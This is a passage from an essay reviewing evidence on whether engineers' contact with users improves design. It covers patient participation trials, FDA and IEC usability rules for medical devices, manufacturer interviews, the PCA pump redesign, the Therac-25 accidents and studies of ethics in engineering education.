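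The groups' choices are more informative. Groups with patients put more weight on access to primary care, support for patients managing their own illness and patients' part in treatment decisions. Groups of professionals alone put more weight on reducing emergency visits and on the technical quality of treatment for single diseases. Prompt appointments were the patients' second-highest priority, but none of the professionals in the control communities chose them. Patients also changed their minds, initially wanting more respect and empathy from staff, which few professionals supported, but giving this less priority after the discussions.

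Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%, and the groups took about 10% longer to agree. Professionals were just as willing to act on the results. The trial had only three communities on each side, so one unusually persuasive group of patients could have made a large difference, although the effect was still big enough to be statistically significant. Boivin and colleagues did not measure whether care improved. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, calls the trial the most rigorous study it found but notes that the trial could not assess whether local officials would carry out the priorities.

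Setting priorities also takes different knowledge from designing a device. Patients know as well as anyone whether they would prefer a prompt appointment or a better-coordinated hospital, but most lack the knowledge needed to design an alarm, such as which tones a small speaker can produce and how often a sensor gives a false reading. Even if a panel of patients and nurses moved the pump's alarm to the top of the company's list, the engineers could still design a bad alarm.

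### Authority, empathy and knowledge

The Quebec trial can't show whether participation works mainly through authority, because it combined patients' votes, personal contact and a share in the decision. But it counts against the idea that authority is all that matters. When each participant privately listed five priorities at the end, the professionals' lists had moved towards the patients', which being outvoted would not explain. The professionals may have learned something, sympathized with the patients or wanted to stand by the agreement. A larger trial could separate these explanations by giving some communities only the written votes and others a meeting without a joint decision.

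The German projects weakly suggest that knowledge matters more than empathy. Projects with more participation had more team members who had learned about the users' work directly from users (correlation 0.62). But participation was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how much developers said they cared about users. Nearly all the developers said they cared a great deal, which left little room for a difference to appear. Teams that cared more also reported more stress and less success, so caring more did not obviously help them.

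Some of the managers that Keil and Carmel interviewed described projects in which authority was clearly the obstacle. At one software company, marketing staff insisted that they already knew what customers needed. When a development manager warned them that the product would miss its objectives, they offered to change the objectives. The manager called the result "a dismal failure". At a maker of electrical products that was closing shipping sites, management let developers consult only supervisors, to keep the plan secret from the workers. More empathetic developers would have faced the same restriction. The developers held the kind of workshop that managers usually rate highly, but the people who would use the system weren't there.

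Two experiments seem to test the role of authority directly. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) reports a 19-month study of 516 accounting clerks. Clerks who could give opinions but not influence the outcome came to view the new system more favourably than clerks with no say, but their performance improved no more. Clerks with real influence improved most in both attitude and performance. *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, which Hunton also co-wrote, reports that the performance of 144 clerks rose with their influence over the design of a payroll screen.

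Neither result can be relied on. A university investigation concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers, and by June 2015 journals had retracted 31 of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The investigation did not show that the participation experiments were fabricated. But Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct* reports that 25 of the retracted articles dated from 1996 to 2013, and both experiments appeared in that period.

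The other statistics barely measure authority, because they count very different activities as "participation", such as leading the project team, approving a budget or commenting on a prototype. Abelein and Paech reviewed 86 studies, and only four examined whether users or developers were mainly responsible for the work. The one that covered data quality found correlations no stronger than 0.16, positive or negative, so there is little sign that putting users in charge makes a system much better or worse.

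This mixing of activities strengthens the criticism that participation often amounts to consultation without power. If most projects only ask users for comments, a weak average effect may reflect weak participation. Weber, Unterrainer and Hoege (2019) raise a related doubt about research on participation at work, which Wagner and colleagues had judged "largely disappointing". Weber and colleagues' meta-analysis includes democratic enterprises, where employees share in running the company. The argument is reasonable, but its supporters can excuse almost any disappointing result by saying that users didn't have enough power. Testing it requires studies that measure users' decision-making power before the project's outcome is known.

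There is better evidence that contact often has little influence on design. For *Are Engineers Condemned to Design?*, Vukelja, Müller and Opwis surveyed Swiss software developers in 2006. Of the 77 who answered a question about contact with end users, 55 had direct contact, but only 21 said they used it to set requirements or design the interface. Another 22 did not say how they used it, so the true number may be higher. Boivin and colleagues report that health organisations similarly tend to place one or two patients, without preparation, on a committee chaired by professionals. In the Quebec trial, by contrast, patients had a day's preparation, a trained moderator and several other patients alongside them.

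Even a nurse with the right to delay a pump's release would need that kind of preparation early. Once the engineers have chosen the speaker, the nurse can still reject the alarm, but the other available tones may sound much the same.

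## Medical devices in interviews, field studies and accident reports

Regulators expect makers of medical devices to study users, such as the nurses who respond to alarms, before selling a device. How much the makers learn depends on whom they ask, who hears the answers and whether anyone has to act on them.

### What regulators expect makers to learn

In the United States, the main document is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which FDA revised in August 2026. The revision updated definitions and removed a report template but left the process largely unchanged, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy.

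The FDA recommends that device makers begin by describing a device's users, the places where they will use it and its user interface, which includes alarms, labels and training as well as buttons and screens. Users can include the people who install and clean the device, and relatives who operate it at home. The FDA advises makers to consider traits such as users' eyesight, dexterity, memory and literacy, and whether a room is too dark to read a display, too cluttered to move around in, or too noisy to tell one alarm from another. A pump maker who follows this advice should therefore find out what other alarms are used on the ward.

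In contextual inquiry, an observer watches people use a similar device in its normal setting and asks them why they use it as they do. Makers can also hold interviews, search complaint files, or have a specialist check the interface against design principles. FDA lets makers choose the methods that suit the device and does not ask the design engineers to do the observing themselves, so a company could follow its advice without any of those engineers entering a hospital.

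The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC (2020), combines a 2015 text with a 2020 amendment, and IEC plans to keep it unchanged until 2028. The standard sets out a process in which a maker specifies how people will use the device, identifies the errors and hazards that could follow, and tests the interface during and after its design. It does not prescribe methods for these activities, as the German consultancy Johner Institut notes.

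Under the 2020 amendment, makers must now consider social conditions in the setting, such as teamwork, stress and shift length, according to Medical Device HQ's *What is new in the IEC 62366-1 AMD1:2020?* They must also explain how the people in the final test represent the intended users, Emergo by UL reports. An engineer would probably learn more about stress by observing a night shift than by reading a list of job titles, but the standard allows makers to rely on secondhand information.

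### When a finding has to change the design

FDA's expectations become stricter as a device gets closer to the market:

| Stage | Source of the finding | What FDA expects the maker to do |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Watching or interviewing users of existing devices | Take the finding into account in the design |
| Formative evaluation | Trying out mock-ups and prototypes | Decide whether the design needs to change, then test any change |
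| Hazard control | All earlier research | Design the hazard out if possible, otherwise add a safeguard, and rely on warnings or training last |
| Validation | Testing the final design with at least 15 people from each group of users | Reduce any error that could cause serious harm, if practicable, and test the change |

FDA does not spell out which excuses it will reject until validation. A maker cannot respond to a dangerous flaw by promising to fix it in the next version, or by relying on more training without evidence that the training works. It can leave the flaw in place only if it shows that reducing the risk further is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

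These are recommendations rather than law, although American regulations require makers to validate their designs. Not every maker has to send FDA the test results, and a companion guidance, which the Federal Register (2026) announced in May, explains when they should. The decision depends on how long people have used the interface safely, how complex it is and how well existing safeguards work, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*.

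An engineer who hears in the first year that nurses confuse two alarm tones therefore has no specific obligation to change them. If nurses confuse the tones in the final test, the problem could delay approval, and by then the company may have ordered thousands of speakers. FDA points out that design changes are easier and cheaper during formative evaluation, so a well-managed company would act sooner even without a specific obligation.

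The final test can also miss rare errors. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of catching a mistake that one user in ten makes (1 − 0.9¹⁵), but only a 14% chance if one user in a hundred makes it. Makers therefore need to know which unusual situations to include in the test, and observing real use is one of the better ways to find them.

### Asking the surgeon about the nurse's device

Makers often consult people who will never use the device. Money, Barnett and colleagues (2011), in *The role of the user within the medical device design and development*, interviewed senior staff at 11 manufacturers and asked each to discuss one device. Six had consulted the kinds of people who would use it, mostly surgeons who would use orthopaedic products. The other five had left out at least one important group:

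| Type of device | Intended users | People consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Heart device | Health professionals and the public | Health professionals |
| Spectroscopy device | Health professionals | Electronics experts |
| Throat device | General health practitioners | Purchasing representatives and a "clinical champion" |
| Vital signs monitor | Nurses and other clinicians | Physicians |
| Wound care device | Patients at home | Surgeons |

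A clinical champion is a prominent doctor who supports a product. Makers believed these doctors could speak for nurses and patients, and some had a commercial reason to consult them. The maker of the wound care device said that surgeons choose the product and persuade patients to use it, so consulting patients who had no influence over sales "may actually be a waste of resources". The maker of the throat device joked that the most helpful thing a user could provide was reliable sales figures for the third year.

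Other reasons were more practical. Makers feared that ethics committees would take years to approve research with patients, and that rivals would overtake them in the meantime. One maker complained that if you asked 100,000 users you would get 99,999 different opinions. Only one of the 11 makers regularly used formal methods such as focus groups, and six of its employees had learned about them on a university course. Some makers judged a finished device by whether they heard bad news about it, which would miss any problem nurses had got used to.

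The surgeons' opinions may have been good on some questions. A surgeon can judge whether a wound device will heal a wound, but probably not whether a patient with arthritis can change its dressing alone. Contact with surgeons could even do harm by leaving engineers wrongly confident that they understand the users.

Money and colleagues recruited the companies through a research partnership, and 11 interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The study is also old, published about a year after usability engineering became a legal requirement for devices sold in Europe, so makers may have improved since. But it explains how a company can talk to clinicians constantly and still know little about the people who will use its devices.

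### Engineers who need permission from sales

More recent interviews found manufacturers more willing to watch devices in use. *Human factors in the design of medical devices*, by Privitera, Evans and Southee, presents case studies of 18 manufacturers, 15 of them American. All 18 involved users in some way, and development staff at 13 observed clinical settings. The researchers chose companies familiar with industrial design, so these practices may be less common in the industry as a whole.

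Ten companies said that getting access to users was difficult. Hospitals wanted training and credentials well before a visit, and privacy laws had ended casual shadowing. At large companies, engineers also needed the sales team's approval before meeting users. Sales staff have good reason to protect customer relationships, but they may prefer to send engineers to hospitals that like the product. Two companies sent only senior engineers, while junior staff learned about clinical work partly from online videos.

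Companies reported problems besides access. Eleven complained that users didn't understand product development, ten that users had unrealistic or unspoken expectations, such as a share of the rights to an invention, and seven about users' egos. Users also expected payment, and one company said the cost forced it to base decisions on too few opinions. An interviewee at another company described its paid medical advisers as the top 5% of the world and unlike the mass market.

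Companies also sometimes kept little record of what staff learned on a visit. Staff sometimes took notes, but often they only reflected afterwards on what they had seen, and one company had no good way to sort the notes by relevance. Companies that held workshops with surgeons generally did not write formal reports on the results. If the engineer who noticed the kinked tube changes jobs, the company may lose that knowledge.

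Some interviewees thought exposure had changed how people at their company thought. One said that after a programme of contextual inquiry, people in the office talked about which problems to solve instead of what colour things should be. Another said the company's very clever staff had assumed users thought as they did, until tests proved them wrong. These are managers' impressions of their own companies, and Privitera and colleagues did not check whether the devices became safer.

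### Forty-seven interviews and an unchanged plan

Martin and Barnett (2012), in *Integrating the results of user research into medical device development*, traced what happened to the user research findings in one project. A small British company led a team that had about £1 million of public money to develop a portable laser scanner. The scanner produced images of parts of the body so that staff could carry out common procedures more quickly and less painfully. Martin joined the team in the second month to study users.

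Martin first interviewed 47 healthcare workers at two hospitals. They challenged the plan in two ways:

- The team expected the scanner to be useful mainly to staff who take blood samples, but the interviews revealed a greater need in kidney and cancer care.
- The team wanted a device the size of a camcorder, but staff expected it to stay in one clinic. They cared more about positioning it quickly beside the patient.

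The developers reacted well. One said speed would have to become a priority for the hardware and software. The developers then carried on with the original plan, saying they would consider the findings when they came to sell the device.

Later, Martin watched 12 healthcare workers use a prototype with patients. The workers struggled to manoeuvre it in small consulting rooms, and some patients could not comfortably get into position. Because of delays elsewhere, the study finished in the project's final month. The developers asked for the images of patients but not the usability findings.

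The developers knew the interviews mainly through a 39-page report and a presentation at a meeting with a full agenda. Martin and Barnett suggest that recordings of the staff might have had more effect, and cite advice that developers should meet users directly. The scanner project is consistent with that advice, but the developers might have kept to the plan even if they had gone to the hospitals and seen the small consulting rooms themselves.

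Direct contact with clinicians may even have caused some of the trouble. The original idea came from informal conversations with a few of them, and the team had built its funding application and schedule around that idea. Martin and Barnett suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against existing beliefs. If they are right, the team gave those few conversations more weight than the 47 later interviews partly because the conversations came first.

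A simpler explanation is that no technical task in the project plan depended on the results of the user research. The public funder required the team to involve users but not to show that it would use what it learned. Martin and Barnett recommend formal decision points at which a team must either act on such findings or record why it has not. Such a rule could have forced a discussion in month 17, when the design would have been easier to change.

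They do not claim that the scanner would have been better if the team had listened. Martin also had a stake in the account, having done the research that the developers ignored. Still, the developers praised the findings of that research, so asking engineers whether they found user research valuable would be a misleading way to measure its effect.

### A safer pump for pain relief

A pump for patient-controlled analgesia provides the best evidence that studying users and then redesigning a device can reduce errors. Patients press a button to give themselves a small dose of a painkiller such as morphine. Beforehand, a nurse programs the pump with the dose, the shortest permitted time between doses and the concentration of the drug. The pump then calculates how much liquid to deliver:

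volume = dose ÷ concentration

Suppose the nurse sets a dose of 2 mg and enters a concentration of 1 mg per millilitre. The pump will deliver 2 ml each time. If the drug's concentration is really 5 mg per millilitre, the patient will receive 10 mg, five times the intended dose, while the screen shows 2 mg.

*Programming errors contribute to death from patient-controlled analgesia* (Vicente, Kada-Bekhaled and colleagues, 2003) describes a 19-year-old woman who died after a caesarean section, apparently because of this mistake. The paper estimates that programming errors with the same type of pump had killed between 65 and 667 people. The range is wide because hospitals report only a small and uncertain share of such deaths. Even the higher figure is about one death per 33,000 patients, so a nurse could use the pump for an entire career without seeing one.

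Lin, Vicente and colleagues had already redesigned the pump's interface at the University of Toronto. *Applying human factors to the design of medical equipment* (1998) describes how they observed the pump in hospital use and analysed in detail the steps needed to program it. The commercial pump showed nurses a long series of short messages on a small screen, but never the whole sequence. The new interface had fewer steps and clearer wording, and showed users their progress and what they had entered.

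In laboratory tests, people programmed the new interface faster than the old one, found it less mentally demanding and made roughly half as many errors. *Patient safety, potential adverse drug events, and medical device design* (Lin, Vicente and Doyle, 2001) reports a test with nurses experienced with the commercial pump. Some entered the wrong drug concentration on the old interface, but none did on the new one. This improvement is more impressive because their experience should have favoured the old interface.

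These tests come closer to measuring harm than most research on exposure, because they recorded an error that can kill patients. But the studies were small, the researchers were testing their own design, and they didn't measure patient outcomes. The nurses also worked in a laboratory, where other patients didn't interrupt them while they programmed the pump.

The tests also didn't compare designers who had visited a ward with designers who hadn't. They compared two interfaces, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the researchers' observations. The researchers had also analysed the task step by step and applied established design principles, and they did not have to fit the result into a manufacturer's existing hardware and schedule. A specialist who had never seen a ward might have noticed that the old screen gave no overview. Observation was probably more useful for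 discovering how nurses really worked and where they got confused.

The commercial pump's designers may have visited wards too. If they did, the difference between the interfaces would reflect how each team used its visits. To isolate the effect of visiting, researchers would need to compare several teams that used the same method and differed only in whether the designers watched the nurses themselves.

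### The Therac-25 and the engineers who found nothing

The Therac-25 accidents are a difficult case for the idea that engineers will understand a danger once they go to where it happened. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events.

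The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the machine fired the stronger beam without the target in the way, the patient could receive many times the intended dose.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL investigated but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the system and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The investigation led to a design decision, the third level of the outcome ladder, but the overdoses continued.

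In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She quickly moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and confirmed the other settings. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave her no useful information. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had already received one overdose, received another. She could not see or hear him because the video link was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

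AECL engineers came the next day and ran tests, but they could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The hospital's staff heard that the machine could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock, but an outside firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital began using the machine again. In April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message, and both patients died.

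The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They eventually learned to produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished correcting the treatment type during that time, part of the software did not register the change. The beam then stayed at the strength for X-rays while the turntable moved to the position for electrons. When Hager reported this to AECL, an engineer there could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained how quickly to type.

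The operator typed fast because she entered the same kinds of settings for patient after patient. Engineers testing the machine carefully had no reason to type like that. FDA now warns makers that people in a test may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". The operator knew how fast she worked but could not have known that it mattered, much as the factory staff in von Hippel and Tyre's study knew about the yellow circuit boards without knowing that they mattered.

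Hager and the operator succeeded by combining Hager's understanding of the machine with the operator's routine, which triggered the fault. In most of the factory visits that Tyre and von Hippel studied, engineers could diagnose a problem by inspecting the equipment, because a fault such as a loose screw was still there when they looked. But the Therac-25's fault appeared only during a few seconds of fast typing.

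The engineers also arrived with a strong belief that an overdose was impossible. Someone less certain might have spent a week at the keyboard with the operator after hearing her story. AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton. The engineers could have learned more from a file comparing the accidents, which would have been mediated exposure, than from another day with the machine.

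Better visits would not have made the Therac-25 safe. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software flaw, but its separate protective circuits prevented overdoses. AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. An engineer could have questioned that decision without visiting a hospital or knowing how fast operators typed. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different software fault, so fixing the one that Hager and the operator found would not have prevented it.

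The case is famous because the visits failed, so it can't show how often visits succeed. It is still a reason to distrust a visit that finds nothing, because when an engineer cannot reproduce an accident, the fault may depend on something the operator does without thinking.

### The missing comparison between makers

Almost no study compares device safety between makers that send engineers to hospitals and makers that don't. The pump experiments show that a good method can produce an interface that leads to fewer dangerous errors. The interviews and the scanner project show some ways makers fail to learn from users or to act on what they learn. None of this evidence can be used to estimate how many injuries an engineer's visit prevents.

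Counting accidents would not easily fill the gap. Hospitals report few of them, and a maker whose engineers visit often may hear about more accidents even if its devices are safer. Visits may be most common among makers with the most dangerous devices or the largest safety budgets, which would confound this comparison too.

Validation tests could provide a better measure, since many makers already use them to record serious errors by representative users. Researchers could compare the errors in each product's first validation test, before the maker corrects anything, and record whether the design engineers had watched users themselves or only read a specialist's findings. A large company with dozens of similar projects could randomly choose which engineers watch users. It would need to use the same test for every project and include rare situations, since a standard test with 15 nurses could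 easily miss a rare problem like Malfunction 54.

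## Engineering courses that send students to users

A university can arrange for engineering students to visit a hospital before they have jobs or launch deadlines. A company that wants the same visit for its engineers has to pay for their time and persuade the hospital to let them in. If the effect of the visit lasted, one course could improve every product a graduate later worked on.

### Service learning, clinical immersion and ethics classes

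In service learning, students earn course credit by designing and building something for a community partner, such as a charity or a school. A team might spend a year making a large switch that lets a disabled child turn on a toy, and meet the child several times. Students can learn facts this way and see whom their work is for. A partner with enough say can reject a bad design, but not every partner has that much say. *A systematic literature review of reciprocity in engineering service-learning/community engagement*, by Delaine, Redick and Radhakrishnan, covers research on how reciprocal these partnerships are. The Online Ethics Center points out that engineers have no formal training in working with communities and often have to improvise.

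In clinical immersion, biomedical engineering students follow doctors, nurses and technicians through their working day and look for problems that a device might solve. This is very similar to sending a pump engineer to a ward, except that the students usually arrive before anyone has chosen a product. They can therefore act on what they see without designing around parts the company has already bought, such as a speaker. But like von Hippel and Tyre's developers, they can't yet tell which details will matter.

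Engineering ethics classes mostly use professional codes, case studies and discussion. Some teachers also bring in people affected by engineering, or ask students to imagine a situation from those people's point of view. Research on the second approach is scarce. *A Systematized Literature Review of Scholarship on Ethical Development and Perspective-Taking* screened 31 records and found only five relevant articles.

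Asking students on the last day whether they now understand users better is the easiest way to evaluate all three kinds of course, but a poor one. Students who have just spent a month on the wards will probably say yes, partly because they enjoyed it and partly because they know what their teacher hopes to hear. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether another month of ordinary classes would have had the same effect. Students also give these answers years before most of them will design anything that could hurt someone.

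Students who choose these courses may also differ from other engineering students before they enrol. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) summarises Canney and Bielefeldt's surveys of engineering students at five American universities, which covered 1,000 students at the start of a year and 698 at the end. Canney and Bielefeldt measured social responsibility, which they define as a feeling of personal and professional obligation to help others. Environmental engineering students scored higher than civil engineers, who scored higher than mechanical engineers, and women scored higher than men. The gaps between subjects were widest in the first year, before courses could have had much effect. Students in a service course that attracts many environmental engineers will therefore tend to score well even if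 the course has no effect on them.

A clinical immersion programme with more applicants than places could choose students at random. The applicants who missed out would provide a fair comparison, and the university could contact both groups again once they were working.

### Contact with users and product ratings at MIT

Few evaluations score what students make, but *A study of the role of user-centered design methods* (Lai, Honda and Yang, 2010) did so in a product design course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 72 students were mid-career professionals from fields such as defence and software, so they were closer to working engineers than undergraduates are. Each of the 18 teams had one semester and $800 to find an unmet need and build a prototype that met it. One project was a reusable container for carrying speciality drinks.

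The teams filled in a form each time they gathered information from users, recording whom they met, for how long and what they learned. The forms covered observation, interviews and surveys, although surveys are mediated exposure. At the end, six outside designers and engineers watched a 15-minute presentation by each team and rated the product from 1 to 5 on 11 questions. The ratings did not count towards students' grades.

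The table shows how closely several of the ratings went with the amount of contact over the whole course:

| Rating | Number of contacts | Number of people | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets a real need | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Useful | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Easy to use | 0.04 | −0.51 | 0.06 |
| Desirable | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Quality of the prototype | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

More contact with users was not associated with better products. One team spent almost three times as long with users as any other and finished in the middle third of the rankings. Another surveyed 55 people at one stage, far more than any other team, and finished in the bottom third. Lai and colleagues suggest that the quality of contact may matter more than the quantity, and that a large group of users may have conflicting opinions that are hard to combine into one design.

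The only strong correlation in the table is negative, between the number of people consulted and ease of use, and it may well be due to chance. Lai and colleagues compared 23 measures of contact with 13 ratings, including two averages, which makes 299 correlations. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce about 15 significant correlations on average, but they found only four.

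The other three significant results reflect one finding, that contact with users while teams were choosing a concept correlated with a better prototype (0.48). Lai and colleagues suggest from this that returning to the same users with a developing design may be especially valuable. The idea is sensible, but only two teams reported any contact while choosing a concept, and one of them received the second-highest rating in the class. In the next stage, when teams were building their prototypes, one team from the top third and one from the bottom third contacted users, and the correlation with prototype quality was slightly negative.

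Course schedules make it difficult to study the effects of students meeting users late in a project. In *Co-Creating a Model of Empathy in Engineering Design*, Sanders, Hess and colleagues held workshops where they asked ten design instructors for examples of students empathising with users. Most of the examples came from the early stages of a project. Sanders and colleagues think one reason is that a semester is too short for students to build a prototype and take it back to users.

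The MIT study also can't rule out a real benefit. With 18 teams, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Every team had to contact users, so the study compares more contact with less and could miss a benefit that came from the first few conversations. Struggling teams may also have gone back to users for help, which would hide a benefit.

No users tried the products, and reviewers rated them after seeing only a presentation, which most teams designed like a pitch to investors. Ratings of whether a product met a real need correlated at 0.90 with ratings of how well the team presented. This may be because real needs are easier to present, or because a good speaker can make a trivial need sound urgent. The MIT course also had no measure of safety, unlike the Nephrotex game, which scored membranes on their reliability and effect on blood.

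Teamwork predicted ease-of-use ratings better than contact with users did. Reviewers rated prototypes easier to use when team members reported professional communication (0.70) and mutual respect (0.68). Lai and colleagues think that teams that worked well together finished more of their prototypes, which made the prototypes look easier to use. So a team that spends more time interviewing users may have too little left to make its product work.

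### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

Even a good course with users may be working against the rest of the degree. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage*, followed 245 students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. They rated how important several things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5:

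| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

The belief that declined most was the one that service learning and clinical immersion most directly encourage. Students also became less interested in social goals such as improving society and helping people in need, though this decline was smaller. Their average "social consciousness" score fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth.

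The questions about careers do not show that students stopped caring about users. A student who has seen which engineers get promoted may conclude that understanding users does little for a career, and still think it should. Such a change in what students expect employers to reward could affect their later decisions as much as caring less about users would.

Cech concludes that the degrees caused the decline by placing little emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Cech measured emphasis by asking students how important these subjects were to their programme, and students who already care about ethics may notice it more. Perceived emphasis, gender and university together explained only about 6% of the variation in how students' social consciousness changed. Perceived emphasis had almost no relationship with changes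 in students' ratings of understanding how people use machines. All the students were engineers, so the decline could also happen to many people between 18 and 22.

In an interview with the American engineering society NSPE, Cech attributed the problem to the culture of engineering rather than to cold-hearted engineers. That culture includes what Cech calls depoliticization, the belief that engineers can and should keep political and cultural questions apart from technical work. Students who learn this might enjoy a month at a hospital and still see it as a break from real engineering.

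A later study did not find the same decline. Howland and colleagues surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines in 2015, 2017 and 2019. They used four questions very similar to Cech's and compared their results with an expanded version of Cech's study with 326 students. Social consciousness fell from 2.94 to 2.74 in Cech's sample, but only from 2.97 to 2.95 in theirs, which was not significant. The scores may not be directly comparable, because Cech's 2010 paper describes the scale as having four points in one place and five in another.

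The newer study also had some mildly encouraging results. In all three surveys, students ranked health and safety first among seven considerations in engineering work. By their final year, more of them disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that risky uses of a technology are entirely the users' responsibility. But they ranked social considerations last every time, and someone can sincerely put safety first while having little interest in how nurses use a pump at night.

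The students who took part may have been more conscientious than most. Only 226 of the 757 who answered the first survey answered all three. Howland and colleagues found no difference in starting scores between students who stayed and those who dropped out, but students willing to complete three long ethics surveys might still develop differently from those who aren't. The two samples also came from different universities and different decades. The safest conclusion is that concern for the public sometimes declines during an engineering degree but does not have to.

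Neither study tested whether contact with users protects students from the decline. A survey by Harding and colleagues, which Howland and colleagues summarise, is a reason to be careful about assuming it does. It questioned 450 engineering students twice, two years apart. By the second survey, they were doing more community projects and volunteering, but were also more likely to cheat. The projects probably didn't cause the cheating, but helping a community did not guarantee better conduct elsewhere.

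### What ethics teaching changes

Researchers have evaluated ethics teaching in general much more often than contact with affected people, and have pooled the results several times. Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. Watts and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving*, combined 66 studies with 10,069 participants, found sizable benefits, and concluded that ethics teaching had improved considerably over the previous decade. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* covered 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness.

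The choice of outcome may explain part of this disagreement. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which drew on 30 studies, concluded that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately. An average that combines a quiz on the professional code with a measure of cheating is hard to interpret, because a course can easily improve one without changing the other.

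Results from engineering classes vary in the same way. Howland and colleagues describe a graduate class that taught a particular method of ethical reasoning. Students' scores rose on a test of reasoning about engineering ethics but not on a general test of moral judgment. In another study, neither a semester-long ethics course nor a shorter module significantly improved scores on the general test. Students may learn what a course teaches without becoming better at judging unfamiliar problems, which are often the hardest ones engineers face.

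These averages are weak evidence about exposure because they pool many kinds of courses. Students in a class that discusses a bridge collapse, for example, may never meet anyone affected by it. Even the large benefits that Watts and colleagues found therefore support teaching ethics but don't show that meeting affected people helps.

Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues note in *How Do We Know What Works* that ethics programmes vary considerably in effectiveness, so a good average does not guarantee that a particular course works. Some programmes may even backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not work as hoped and, if anything, seemed to encourage people to rationalise those practices. The paper suggests that reforming institutions may do more than reforming individuals. In engineering, that would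 mean changing who can delay a product rather than trying to train graduates to be brave enough to object.

### From the classroom to the first job

The European engineering education society SEFI points out that the true test of ethics teaching comes in graduates' careers, when teachers can no longer observe them. Some people hope that students who have watched others struggle with a device will remember it for the rest of their careers, while others expect the lesson to fade within a few years under pressure from deadlines and managers.

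Cech's expanded study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* (2014), followed students until 18 months after graduation. According to a summary of the study, concern for the public did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs. This is evidence against the idea that students lose interest in users only because classes are abstract, and regain it when they work on real products. But it does not show that jobs erase the effects of exposure to users, because most of the decline happened before the students started work and the study did not track who had met users.

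In the same data, some attitudes seem to last better than others. Cech compared students' first answers with their later ones, controlling for gender, university, ethnicity and family income. Students who started one point higher on social consciousness were still about half a point higher at the later survey. For the importance of understanding how people use machines, the remaining difference was about a third of a point. Personal values may be more stable than beliefs about what a career requires, but social consciousness was also measured with four questions rather than one, which gives steadier results.

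New engineers also keep learning about users at work, often without meeting them. *Learning to Anticipate the User in Professional Engineering Work* (Vinson, Davis and Stevens, 2017) reports on a year of interviewing and observing 20 early-career engineers. Their workplaces included a steel mill, a company that tests medical devices and a lift manufacturer.

At the lift manufacturer, a new engineer, Priya, had to make a spreadsheet showing employees which documents they needed to sell, order and install each product. She gave the columns bright colours so people would want to read it, and grouped the documents consistently. Her supervisor, Gabriel, knew more about the people who would use it. For one product sold outside North America, he wanted the order form listed under sales, because the sales staff there had enough technical knowledge to go straight to it. In North America, sales staff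 passed customers to a separate ordering department.

Priya learned this from Gabriel rather than directly from the sales staff, but he could correct her while she was still making the spreadsheet. The drawback is that a new engineer who learns about users from a supervisor also picks up the supervisor's mistakes. If Gabriel had been wrong about the sales staff, nothing in the meetings would have revealed it.

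Engineers also learn at work what to use their knowledge of users for. Vinson and colleagues found that engineers sometimes anticipated what users would do in order to control them. At a supply chain company, engineers tried to make warehouses more efficient by closely controlling how forklift operators worked. An engineer could spend weeks watching the operators and use that knowledge to set a faster pace, which might make the warehouse more dangerous.

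Engineers may keep using methods they learned at university after they join a company. This seems to have happened at the one device maker in Money and colleagues' interviews that regularly used focus groups and similar methods, though that company may have valued the methods before it employed anyone who knew them. Still, skills seem more likely to last than strong feelings about one patient, because an engineer can use the same interviewing technique on every new product.

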